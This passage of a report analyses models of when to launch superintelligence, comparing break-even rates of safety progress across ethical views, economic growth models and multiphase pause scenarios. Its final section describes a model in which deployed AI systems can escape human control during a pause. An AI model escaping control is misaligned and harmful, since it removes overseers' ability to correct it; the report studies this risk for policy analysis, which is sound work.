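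The main result is also about speeding up all technology together, including whatever makes people safer. It doesn't cover a pause on superintelligence that lets safety research continue. 2PM is therefore wrong to conclude from the paper that a pause "merely increases exposure time". That would be true if the pause stopped safety work too, or if safety researchers could learn nothing more without stronger AI.

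### Break-even rates under different ethical views

The table compares the views at a starting risk of 20%. The last two columns assume that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Whose interests count, and the danger of waiting | Break-even rate, points per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, constant hazard of 2.5% | 1.93 | 8 months | 18.6% |
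| Existing people, actual death rate of 0.76%, rising with age | 0.54 | About 8 years | About 8% |
| Whole future, 0.16% a year from Open Philanthropy's survey figures | 0.13 | 24 years | 1.5% |
| Whole future, Binder's 0.1% a year | 0.08 | 29 years | 0.9% |
| Whole future, McAleese's state risks of 0.003% a year | 0.002 | 62 years | 0.03% |
| Whole future, natural extinction at 1 in 870,000 a year | 0.00009 | 93 years | 0.001% |
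| Whole future of a billion years, no background danger | 0.00000008 | 160 years | 0.000001% |

The break-even rate falls by a factor of 24 million from top to bottom, but the best wait only grows from eight months to 160 years. When risk falls at a steady proportional rate, it becomes tiny within a century or two, and even someone who cares only about the far future then gains little by waiting longer. *Astronomical Waste* is therefore a weaker argument for very long delays than its figure of ten million years implies.

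The two views give different answers on whether to wait at all only when the real rate of decline lies between their break-even rates. At 20% risk, this range is 0.08 to 1.93 percentage points a year, or 0.08 to 0.54 with the actual death rate. If the risk is falling by 3 points a year, waiting is better under both views, though for different lengths of time. The views differ most when progress is slow. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, a 20% risk falls by 0.2 points in the first year. The best choice is then to launch at once in Bostrom's basic model, but to wait 79 years in Binder's (calculated here).

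### Mixed views

Many people care about both existing people and the long-run future. A mixed view can give each a weight, measured by how much a successful launch would be worth to it. If success is worth ten times as much for the long-run future as for everyone now alive, the break-even rate at 20% risk is the weighted average

(1 × 1.93 + 10 × 0.08) / 11 = 0.25 points a year.

The weights can be averaged this way because, on either view, lowering P by one percentage point is worth one percent of the value of success. The next table, calculated for this report, uses the constant mortality hazard, Binder's background risk and progress of 10% a year, again from a starting risk of 20%.

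| Weight of the long-run future, relative to existing people | Break-even rate, points per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6.6 years | 10% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 21 years | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 28 years | 1.1% |
| Only the future counts | 0.08 | 29 years | 0.9% |

Even giving future generations and existing people equal weight lengthens the best wait from eight months to more than six years, partly because existing people lose little if the wait is somewhat too long. The future's share of the total also grows during the wait, because people now alive die off faster than humanity is likely to go extinct.

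The weight of ten is an illustration, and counting everyone equally would give a much larger one. Bostrom's 10^23 people living for a billion years would have about 10^19 times as many years of life as everyone now alive could gain from a successful launch (calculated here). At that ratio, existing people have almost no effect on the result. A mixed view gives an intermediate answer only if it limits the weight of the future, for example by holding that we owe much more to people who exist than to people who might. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that mixed views might or might not share the utilitarian conclusion, depending on what they add to utilitarianism.

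### What would raise the impersonal threshold

Someone who counts the whole future could be as impatient to launch as the existing people in Bostrom's model if the background risk, μ, were much higher. At 20% risk, μ would have to be about 2.4% a year to raise the break-even rate to 1.93 points, and humanity would then have a 9% chance of surviving a century without superintelligence. Raising the rate to 0.54 points, the figure based on actual deaths, would take a μ of about 0.7% a year, which gives roughly even odds of surviving the century (calculated here). Few published estimates of the danger from causes other than AI are that high, but AI systems already in use could add to that risk.

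Discounting the future has the same effect as a higher background risk, because the two rates add. With Binder's μ and a pure time discount rate of 3%, the break-even rate at 20% risk is about 2.5 percentage points, higher than for existing people without discounting (calculated here, ignoring the value of the years before launch). Bostrom wrote that his conclusion could survive "some degree" of time discounting, but even without background risk, a discount rate of 0.1% reduces the delay justified by a one-percentage-point cut in catastrophe risk from ten million years to about 12. Utilitarians usually reject this kind of discounting, since it makes a person's suffering matter less merely because they live later.

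Changes in the value of a success can matter as much as changes in P, but Binder treats every success as equally valuable. If waiting gave people time to build better institutions, so that the value of a success grew by 0.1% a year, this growth would offset the background danger in his model, and waiting would be worthwhile even if P did not fall. If the world were becoming more authoritarian and the value of a success were shrinking by 1% a year, the break-even rate at 20% risk would rise from 0.08 to 0.88 points a year (calculated here).

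Making the future less valuable at every date does not change the purely impersonal rate. If the future is worth half as much, a failed launch and a war during the wait both destroy half as much value, so the balance between them stays the same. In a mixed view, the rate does change, because the future gets less weight. In the example above, cutting the value of the future by nine tenths lowers its weight from ten to one and raises the break-even rate from 0.25 points to 1.

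The future would be worth far less if humanity remained in danger after a successful launch. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, the philosopher David Thorstad has emphasised that people mostly assert, without a strong defence, that today's dangers are temporary. If Binder's risk of 0.1% a year continued after a success, humanity would last another 1,000 years on average, and its future would no longer far outweigh the interests of people now alive. But the launch would not protect humanity from anything, so the impersonal break-even rate at 20% risk would be −0.02 points (calculated here). The remaining reasons to hurry would be the benefits to people living at the time.

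## When the gain from AI is economic growth

Economists who model the choice usually measure the gain from AI as higher incomes rather than longer lives. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) models a planner who maximises total well-being. The planner can run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

Waiting does not make the AI safer in this model, so Jones calculates how much risk is tolerable rather than a break-even rate. He acknowledges in his conclusion that it may be best to delay until the risk has fallen, and that calculations like his apply once it can't fall any further.

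### How long to run a risky AI

To weigh growth against death, the planner needs a value for a year of life. Jones starts from the usual US figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's annual consumption. If the AI carries a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the expected loss from running it for another year is 1% of that value, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10% of a year's consumption, so running it is worthwhile at first.

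As people get richer, they will give up a larger multiple of their consumption for another year of life. The planner stops when that multiple reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ. Here γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses value, whereas in Bostrom's model it sets how quickly extra years of life do. The results below come from Jones's 2023 working paper.

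| Curvature, γ | Best running time | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2%, the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature, because the first year would bring a loss worth 12% of consumption and a gain of 10%. The planner switches it on only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7% (calculated here). Jones says he made up both of his risk levels to illustrate the trade-off. For simplicity, he also has all the growth and danger arrive at once, so the running times measure how heavily to use the AI, not calendar time.

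### Why curvature decides the result

Suppose a year of life at today's average US consumption is worth 6 units. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds 0.7 units. A 55-fold rise makes a year worth 10 units, and the value has no upper limit. With a γ of 2, the first doubling adds 0.5 units, the second adds 0.25, and a year can never be worth more than 7 units, however high consumption rises.

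Extinction takes away all 6 or 7 units. Someone with a γ of 2 who would otherwise stay at today's consumption forever should therefore refuse a chance of death above one in seven, even in exchange for unlimited wealth (this report's calculation). Someone in the same position with logarithmic utility should accept any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that implication unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses a γ above 1.

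Curvature also leads rich and poor people to accept different levels of risk. With a γ of 2, someone who consumes half the US average would want to start running the AI at any yearly risk below 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average would want to only if the risk were below 0.8% (calculated here).

### When AI also saves lives

In his second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a single extinction risk at deployment, which is closer to the launch in Bostrom's models. The planner deploys the AI either at once or never. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk at which deploying is better.

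| Curvature, γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, halving mortality raises the tolerable risk far more than unlimited wealth does. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change the chance of being alive, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. He discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the 1% mortality. Halving mortality lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable and alone justifies a 25% risk (calculated here).

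Jones's planner also counts people not yet born. Lowering the discount rate gives the future more weight, which makes this planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves mortality, a much lower discount rate raises the tolerable risk from 30% to 91% for γ = 2 and unlimited consumption. This is because future generations would live longer too, and the population would grow faster forever.

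Like Bostrom's 97%, the 91% comes from comparing deploying AI now with never deploying it. If the risk today were 20%, the same change in discounting would raise the break-even rate only from 0.31 to 0.40 percentage points a year (calculated here). At that 20% risk, even a planner who would accept a 91% risk rather than never deploy AI should wait if safety work can cut the risk by half a percentage point a year.

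### The cost of postponing growth by a year

Jones's second model gives break-even rates once the planner can delay the launch. Suppose an AI is certain to be safe and would permanently raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. Postponing it by a year leaves people about 8% poorer from then on than with no delay.

With logarithmic utility, being 8% poorer lowers utility by 0.08 units a year, however rich people are. Discounted at a total of 2% a year, the loss over the whole future is 4 units. A successful launch is worth 550 units, so each percentage point of extinction risk lowers the expected value of launching by 5.5 units. The year's delay is therefore as bad as 4/5.5, or 0.73, percentage points of extinction risk.

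With a γ of 2, being 8% poorer matters less as people get richer, so the loss from the delay is only 0.67 units. A successful launch is worth 342 units, so the delay is as bad as 0.20 points of extinction risk. With a γ of 3, the figure is 0.11 points. Even if the AI would bring unlimited consumption immediately, a year's delay would be only as bad as 0.29 points of extinction risk at a γ of 2, because people would spend that year with a life worth 6 units instead of 7 (all calculated here).

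The next table gives break-even rates, in percentage points per year, for a launch with almost no risk and for one with a 20% risk (all calculated for this report).

| Curvature, γ | Growth only, near-zero risk | Growth only, 20% risk | Mortality halved, near-zero risk | Mortality halved, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.73 | 0.36 | 1.13 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.20 | Wait regardless | 0.65 | 0.26 |
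| 3 | 0.11 | Wait regardless | 0.59 | 0.19 |

"Wait regardless" means that waiting is better even if safety does not improve. For existing people at the same 20% risk, the break-even rate was 1.93 points under Bostrom's constant hazard and 0.54 with the actual death rate. Faster growth alone is therefore a much weaker reason to hurry than longer life. If safety work removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, growth alone would justify a launch only once the risk fell below about 6% with logarithmic utility, or 1.6% with a γ of 2 (calculated for this report at today's incomes).

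Jones chose 10% growth as a deliberately generous assumption about AI. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute reach 15% a year by 2030 in their most extreme scenario, while AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth in their modest scenario. An analysis by RAND suggests that AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If growth rose permanently to 15%, postponing a safe launch by a year would be as bad as adding 0.96 percentage points of extinction risk with logarithmic utility, or 0.22 points with a γ of 2. Adding RAND's 3.8 points to Jones's 2% growth instead gives 0.43 and 0.14 points (calculated here). The curvature of the utility function affects these results more than the choice between the two growth forecasts.

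### A pause that makes AI safer

Jones's first model has no growth except what the AI provides. Tom Houlden's (2024) extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off. This shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15 in the almost logarithmic case. When γ is 2, the best running time falls from 4.5 years to zero (calculated for this report, for discount rates of 2% to 5%). Running the AI is less attractive because it now adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and because extinction would destroy a future that was getting richer even without the AI.

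Houlden then supposes that a pause lowers the AI's yearly extinction risk, which starts at 1%. The AI raises growth to 30% a year while it runs. The table shows how fast this risk must fall each year, as a share of its current level, for a short pause to be worthwhile. The figures are this report's calculations from his set-up.

| Curvature, γ | Best running time without a pause, 2% discounting | Required fall per year, 2% discounting | Required fall per year, 4% discounting |
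|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 70 years | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 4.1% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 8 months | 5.4% | 8.4% |

Higher curvature seems to make a pause harder to justify here, the reverse of the earlier result. This is because a planner with high curvature runs the AI only briefly, so a lower yearly risk has little time to help. But the required fall in total risk over the whole run still shrinks as curvature rises, from about 0.6 percentage points per year of pause to 0.1 and then 0.03 (calculated here, with 2% discounting).

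Houlden's own results are less favourable to pausing. He tested a six-month pause that cut the yearly risk by 5% or 10%. It raised welfare only when curvature was low and either the discount rate was low or the cut was 10%. His results conflict with this calculation, because a 5% cut in six months is roughly 10% a year, which exceeds every figure in the table.

He also searched for the best length of pause. When the yearly risk fell by 10% a year, the best pauses in some cases were 5 and 13 years, which lowered the yearly risk to 0.6% and 0.27% respectively. He originally found no worthwhile pause at higher curvature, but in August 2025 he reported that a coding error had affected this search and that the corrected code found worthwhile pauses in further cases. The correction doesn't cover the six-month results.

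Some later economic models address similar questions but don't give a break-even rate. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), society learns about a dangerous technology by using it and by waiting, and the result is a limit on how fast its use should expand. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two countries racing to deploy advanced AI. Safety improves with research time, but the paper leaves the best deployment date to future work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures the loss from delay by the services that an AI company's customers go without.

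### How much depends on the value of life

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) seems to support far more caution than Jones does. In its main case, where γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3% and AI raises growth to 30% a year, the planner rejects any immediate extinction risk above 0.28%. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) The limit rises to 45% with logarithmic utility and falls to about 0.001% when γ is 2.

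These limits depend on a very high value of life as well as on curvature. Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, a figure he takes from US policy. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum and that, in the main case, a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Using Jones's six and keeping everything else the same would raise the limit from 0.28% to about 16% (calculated here). Citing 0.28% as the largest risk an ordinary cautious society would accept therefore assumes a value of life about 70 times Jones's.

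Houlden also reports a point by the economist Philip Trammell that the ceiling on how good life can get may rise as people invent new products, rather than stay fixed. A person with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine. AI might likewise create goods that no one can buy today at any price, a possibility that the models with a γ above 1 leave out. If such goods raised the ceiling from 7 units to 8, delaying unlimited consumption by a year would have to reduce extinction risk by 0.5 percentage points to break even, instead of 0.29 (calculated here, with a γ of 2).

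### The price of a fall in risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build the AI and asks what they should pay to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's US output per person, about $85,000, even if future generations are given no weight.

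This price converts the economic cost of a delay into the fall in risk needed to justify it. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. A delay with the same one-off cost, about $3,400 per person, would break even if it lowered extinction risk by 0.03 percentage points (calculated here). Postponing faster growth costs more than this because it also lowers incomes in later years. The price is also based on American incomes, and people in poorer countries would pay less in dollars for the same reduction in risk.

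Jones's recommended spending is harder to accept than the price he puts on risk. In the March 2025 version, his main case has the US spend 15.8% of its output each year for ten years, which lowers extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $100,000 per percentage point, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, but the spending comes to about $134,000 per person (calculated here). The model seems to measure the value of life in years of income and the spending in decades of income, which makes safety look ten times too cheap. With matching units, each dollar in the main case would buy at most about 41 cents' worth of safety (calculated here), and the best amount to spend would be zero. Spending could still be worthwhile if the risk were higher, safety work were more effective or future generations counted. For example, with the same effectiveness, a starting risk of 3% would justify spending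 the first dollar.

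## Short and long pauses when safety progress is uneven

Bostrom's models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. He doubts this is realistic, because nobody can yet study the systems that matter most. His multiphase model therefore splits the wait into Phase 1, which runs from today until superintelligence is technically possible, and Phase 2, which is any deliberate pause between that point and the launch. He expects decision-makers to have more control over the pause, since Phase 1 depends mostly on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition.

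### Why progress might come in a burst

During Phase 1, safety researchers can study weaker systems and develop methods they hope will carry over to a more capable one, but they can't yet test those methods on it. Bostrom therefore assumes moderate progress of 5% or 10% a year. Once a capable system exists, researchers can probe how it fails while raising its capabilities slowly, build oversight into it and use it to speed up their own work. He expects a "safety windfall" lasting weeks to months, followed by slower progress once the easiest problems are solved. Eventually, only fundamental research or entirely new designs would help. The rates are illustrative, and he cites no measurements for them.

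| Stage | Length | Share of remaining risk removed per year | Share removed over the stage | Risk bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 3.6 months | 70% | 30% | 3% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 25% | 12% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 23% or 41% | 37% or 25% |
| Slow progress | No end | 2% | – | 53% |

The last two columns are this report's own calculations. The risk bars use Bostrom's settings for this model (a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch) but leave out his risk aversion. Risk falls at a rate of 70% a year during the burst, but the burst is short. Together with the following year, it removes 48% of the risk.

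### Why the best pauses end on the same few dates

The next table gives the best pause lengths Bostrom reports, measured from the start of Phase 2. The starting risk is the risk of launching today, so after a long Phase 1 the risk is already lower when the pause begins. When the starting risk is 1%, it is always best not to pause.

| Phase 1 | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
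| None, then 5% in the moderate stage | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| None, then 10% in the moderate stage | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years at 5% | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 5 years at 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
| 10 years at 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
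| 10 years at 10% | No pause | 3.6 months | 1.0 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years at 5% | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years at 10% | No pause | No pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Across all seven of his starting risks, a pause is best in 44 of the 56 cases, and 32 of those pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the times when a stage ends. When the burst ends after 3.6 months, the risk bar jumps from 3% to 12%, so a system whose risk is between those levels becomes worth launching. The bar jumps again after 1.3 years and 6.3 years.

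With no Phase 1 and 5% progress in the moderate stage, the best pause is 3.6 months for systems with a starting risk of 4.5% to 17%, 1.3 years for those between 22% and 71%, and 6.3 years for those above 92% (calculated here, without risk aversion). For some starting risks between these ranges, risk aversion extends the best pause to the next stage boundary. At a starting risk of 80%, for example, it lengthens the pause from 3.5 years to 6.3.

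The dates have no significance. Bostrom chose the length of 3.6 months, which is 0.3 of a year, and real research would slow down gradually instead of on a particular day.

In the first scenario, a system that starts with a 50% catastrophe risk illustrates how each stage compares with the break-even rate. The figures are this report's own calculations and assume no risk aversion.

| Time into the pause | Risk | Speed at which risk is about to fall, points per year | Break-even rate, points per year |
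|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 60 | 1.2 |
| 3.6 months | 35% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 years | 26% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 6.3 years | 20% | 0.4 | 2.9 |

For the first 1.3 years, the risk falls many times faster than the break-even rate. Progress then slows to 5% a year, about half the break-even rate, so launching becomes the better choice even though it still has a 26% chance of killing everyone.

Under Bostrom's risk-averse settings, the first 3.6 months deliver about two thirds of the total gain from this pause. Waiting another five years would cut the risk from 26% to 20% and lower average utility by only about 3%. The stopping point is also sensitive to the assumed death rate. With the actual rate of 0.76% a year, rising as people age, the best pause from a starting risk of 50% grows from 1.3 years to 5.8, but the best pauses from 5% and 20% don't change (all calculated here).

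### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1 as well as choose the pause. The table gives the best launch date relative to the default of launching at the end of a full Phase 1 without pausing. A minus sign means an earlier launch.

| Default Phase 1 | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years at 5% | −4.7 years | −3.7 years | −3.7 years | +2.2 years | +5.7 years |
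| 5 years at 10% | −4.7 years | −3.7 years | −11 months | +3.0 years | +4.9 years |
| 10 years at 5% | −9.7 years | −8.7 years | −8.7 years | −2.8 years | +9 months |
| 10 years at 10% | −9.7 years | −8.7 years | −5.9 years | −2.0 years | −1.3 months |
| 20 years at 5% | −19.7 years | −18.7 years | −18.7 years | −12.8 years | −9.3 years |
| 20 years at 10% | −19.7 years | −18.7 years | −15.9 years | −12.0 years | −10.1 years |

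A result of −3.7 years with a five-year Phase 1 means skipping all five years and then pausing for 1.3. Across all starting risks, 34 of the 42 cases in which Phase 1 could be shortened favour launching before the default date. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to slow down during the final scaling up and deployment.

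A large safety gain still to come makes today's slower progress less valuable. Without the burst, progress of 5% a year at 50% risk would lower the risk by about 2.5 points in a year, twice the break-even rate of 1.2, so Phase 1 would seem worth waiting through. Because the burst will cut the risk to 26% in any case, a year of Phase 1 lowers the risk at launch by only about 1.3 points, and the break-even rate at that level is 2.5 (calculated here, without risk aversion).

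Launching sooner means launching at higher risk. Suppose risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year during a ten-year Phase 1. Completing Phase 1 and then pausing for 1.3 years leaves a risk of 16%, while skipping Phase 1 and pausing for the same time leaves 26%. On the impersonal view, with Binder's background danger of 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of success is 83% if Phase 1 is completed and 74% if it is skipped. Even for existing people, the advantage of skipping Phase 1 depends on assuming a constant hazard of death. With realistic ages, launching after 1.3 years and after 11.3 years are about equally good, and launching after 5.8 years is best (all calculated here).

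The same logic applies to policies that people adopt for other reasons. Bostrom mentions chip export restrictions, taxes on data centres and laws that make layoffs harder, all of which would probably slow AI a little. In most of his cases this delay would be a drawback, because it would come before the burst of safety progress.

### If ordinary mortality changes during the pause

Bostrom also asks what happens if the death rate changes when Phase 2 begins. In one version it falls to the level he expects after a successful launch, and in another it doubles to 5% a year. These are his results with no Phase 1 and 5% progress in the moderate stage.

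| Starting risk | Mortality unchanged | Collapses, 3% discounting | Collapses, 1.5% discounting | Doubles, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 26.4 years | 43.0 years | 5.6 years |

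He describes the pauses after a collapse in mortality as longer "but not dramatically so". This fits low starting risks and scenarios with a long Phase 1, but here the best pause from a starting risk of 80% nearly triples, and with lower discounting it grows more than fivefold. When hardly anyone dies while waiting, the main reasons left to launch are impatience and the better life afterwards. The risk bar in the moderate stage falls from 37% to 19%, or to 12% with the lower discount rate. If mortality doubles, it rises to 49%. These bars are this report's own calculations and assume no risk aversion.

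Bostrom doubts that medicine would improve so quickly and thinks a sudden change for the worse is more likely. Systems just short of superintelligence could help people make bioweapons or draw countries into war.

### Whether the burst needs the finished system

The case for hurrying through Phase 1 holds only if the burst can't begin until the capable system exists and the burst's size doesn't depend on what researchers learned beforehand.

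Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, gives a good argument for the first in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of any slowdown is research on real AI systems, much of it done by AI, because human safety researchers are too few and too slow. On this view, a pause that comes before AI can do much of the research wastes time that would be more productive later.

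But he also warns against picturing a single pause in which researchers solve the problem, after which the race resumes. He would require developers to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability before moving to the next. If danger arrives level by level, there is no single stage to hurry towards before pausing, and each generation of systems could bring its own smaller burst of safety progress. Gan's model, which counts the dangers that build up during a wait, also gives a contrary result on early pauses.

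The second assumption is weaker. In Bostrom's model, the burst removes the same share of the risk whether researchers had twenty years to prepare or none. But some of the work that makes a late pause useful probably has to start before the pause, such as training researchers, designing tests, securing the computers and agreeing on how inspectors would verify a halt. A 3.6-month burst is too short to do much of this from scratch.

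Suppose the risk is 50%, and the burst and the following year together remove 48% of whatever risk remains. An extra year of Phase 1 would be worthwhile if the groundwork done in it raised that share to just over 50%. From a starting risk of 20%, the share would have to rise to 63% (calculated here, without risk aversion). Someone who thinks the danger is high therefore needs much less confidence in groundwork to reject the advice to hurry than someone who thinks it is moderate.

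The burst of safety progress may also not happen. If risk kept falling by 5% a year after capable systems arrived, the best pause from a starting risk of 50% would be 5.7 years, and the risk at launch would be 37% (calculated here, without risk aversion). The pause would be longer and the launch riskier than in Bostrom's scenario, so a plan for a short pause depends on the burst happening.

### Whether anyone could stop in time

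A commenter on the forum version called Bostrom's approach "the Tokyo Drift strategy", after the car film, because it means accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The model does have a gap here, because it assumes that whoever speeds up will also be able to pause.

The next table shows what happens without the pause, for a starting risk of 50% and a default Phase 1 of ten years at 5%. The figures were calculated for this report using Bostrom's risk aversion and constant mortality hazard, and are scaled so that the best result is 100.

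| Choice | Risk at launch | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Skip Phase 1, then pause 1.3 years | 26% | 100 |
| Skip Phase 1, no pause | 50% | 69 |
| Full Phase 1, then pause 1.3 years | 16% | 91 |
| Full Phase 1, no pause | 30% | 82 |

If the pause is equally likely on both routes, skipping Phase 1 is better only when the chance of pausing is above about 60%. A guaranteed pause of just 3.6 months would also make speeding up the better choice, though narrowly (calculated here).

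Bostrom thinks the easiest kind of pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead. This needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. That might cover the burst of safety progress but probably not the year after it. Carlsmith makes the same point about leads, and racing to reach the capability sooner does not guarantee a larger lead.

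Besides doubting that a pause is feasible, Haggstrom thinks Amodei is strongly motivated to press ahead and worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage him. Amodei has since called for slower capability gains, but the waits he proposes are shorter than Bostrom's burst. Even if risk fell by 70% a year, a wait of 60 to 90 days would remove 18% to 26% of it, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would remove about 5% (calculated here). The waits would come before a model helps build its successors, so they could recur with each generation rather than happen once before a launch.

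Longer pauses require government involvement. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A halt would probably slow these efficiency gains, while automated research could speed them up. He thinks an international agreement based on controlling computing power could hold for at least a few years, but he has serious doubts about decades. A 1.3-year pause fits within his estimate, but a 6.3-year pause may not.

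### The pause people might actually get

Bostrom stresses that a badly executed pause could do more harm than good. It might start too early, seem pointless and leave people less willing to pause when it would help. It might stop civilian work but exempt the military, or push development towards less careful countries. The essay *We're not ready* also warns that calls for an immediate pause could produce only a partial one, with rules in some countries but not others.

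A pause might also last too long. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, especially under a strict global regime that left nowhere for development to continue. A pause might instead leave an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and better algorithms that makes AI advance explosively once the pause ends. In the 50% example, five more years of moderate progress lower the risk by six percentage points, so an overhang that added six points would cancel the benefit.

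A commenter replied that most of the items on Bostrom's list describe failed pauses, and that a successful pause would also halt work on algorithms and end only when there was broad agreement to end it. This is true by definition, but it doesn't make success more likely, and research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than large data centres. Bostrom's list doesn't show that failure is likely either, because he gives no probabilities. He concedes that a failed campaign for a pause might still bring more money for safety research. He also sees some promise in limited deals, such as an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

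### Pauses of months, of years and without end

In the model, the case for pausing is strongest for a pause of a few months once capable systems exist. At a risk of 20%, a 3.6-month pause breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.9 points, and the burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes lowers it by 6 points (calculated here, without risk aversion). The pause would still be worthwhile if the burst were only a sixth as productive as he assumes. There is little to gain only when the risk is already a few percent or less.

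Support for a pause of several years depends much more on the inputs. In Bostrom's results, pauses of more than 1.3 years are justified only with a starting risk of at least 50%, and usually 80%. Carlsmith is more favourable to long pauses. He assumes a death rate of 0.75% a year and a 0.1% yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, and concludes that delay is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for years, though perhaps not for decades.

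Modest concern for future generations also lengthens the wait. A commenter reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk and steady progress of 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and these people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

The multiphase model does not support a permanent pause. Even if the risk starts at 99%, the burst and the following year lower it to 52%, and launching then is better for existing people than never launching (calculated here, with Bostrom's risk aversion). Someone who wants a permanent pause would have to argue that access to the finished system would barely help researchers make it safer. With Bostrom's settings, never launching would be best only if the risk stayed above about 72% however long researchers worked (calculated here).

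## When waiting is itself dangerous

In Bostrom's models, AI can kill everyone only at the moment of launch. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the AI systems that companies already run can escape control while researchers work on making the next ones safer. A month of waiting is therefore worthwhile only if researchers learn enough during it to make up for that danger.

In this model, a catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so the percentages in this section are not directly comparable with Bostrom's extinction risks.

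### Danger at every stage of development

The model covers a takeoff period rather than a single launch. The period runs from the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a company's software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and capability (F) rises from 0 to 1 along the way. The hazard, or monthly rate of catastrophe, combines the two kinds of danger that McAleese distinguished. In this model, state hazard comes from keeping a system of a given capability in use, and step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down therefore increases the total state hazard over the takeoff without changing the total step hazard. During a pause, only state hazard continues.

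Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both. The hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and speed is how fast capability is rising. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current system and of every later one. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A cumulative hazard of 1.386 gives a 75% chance.

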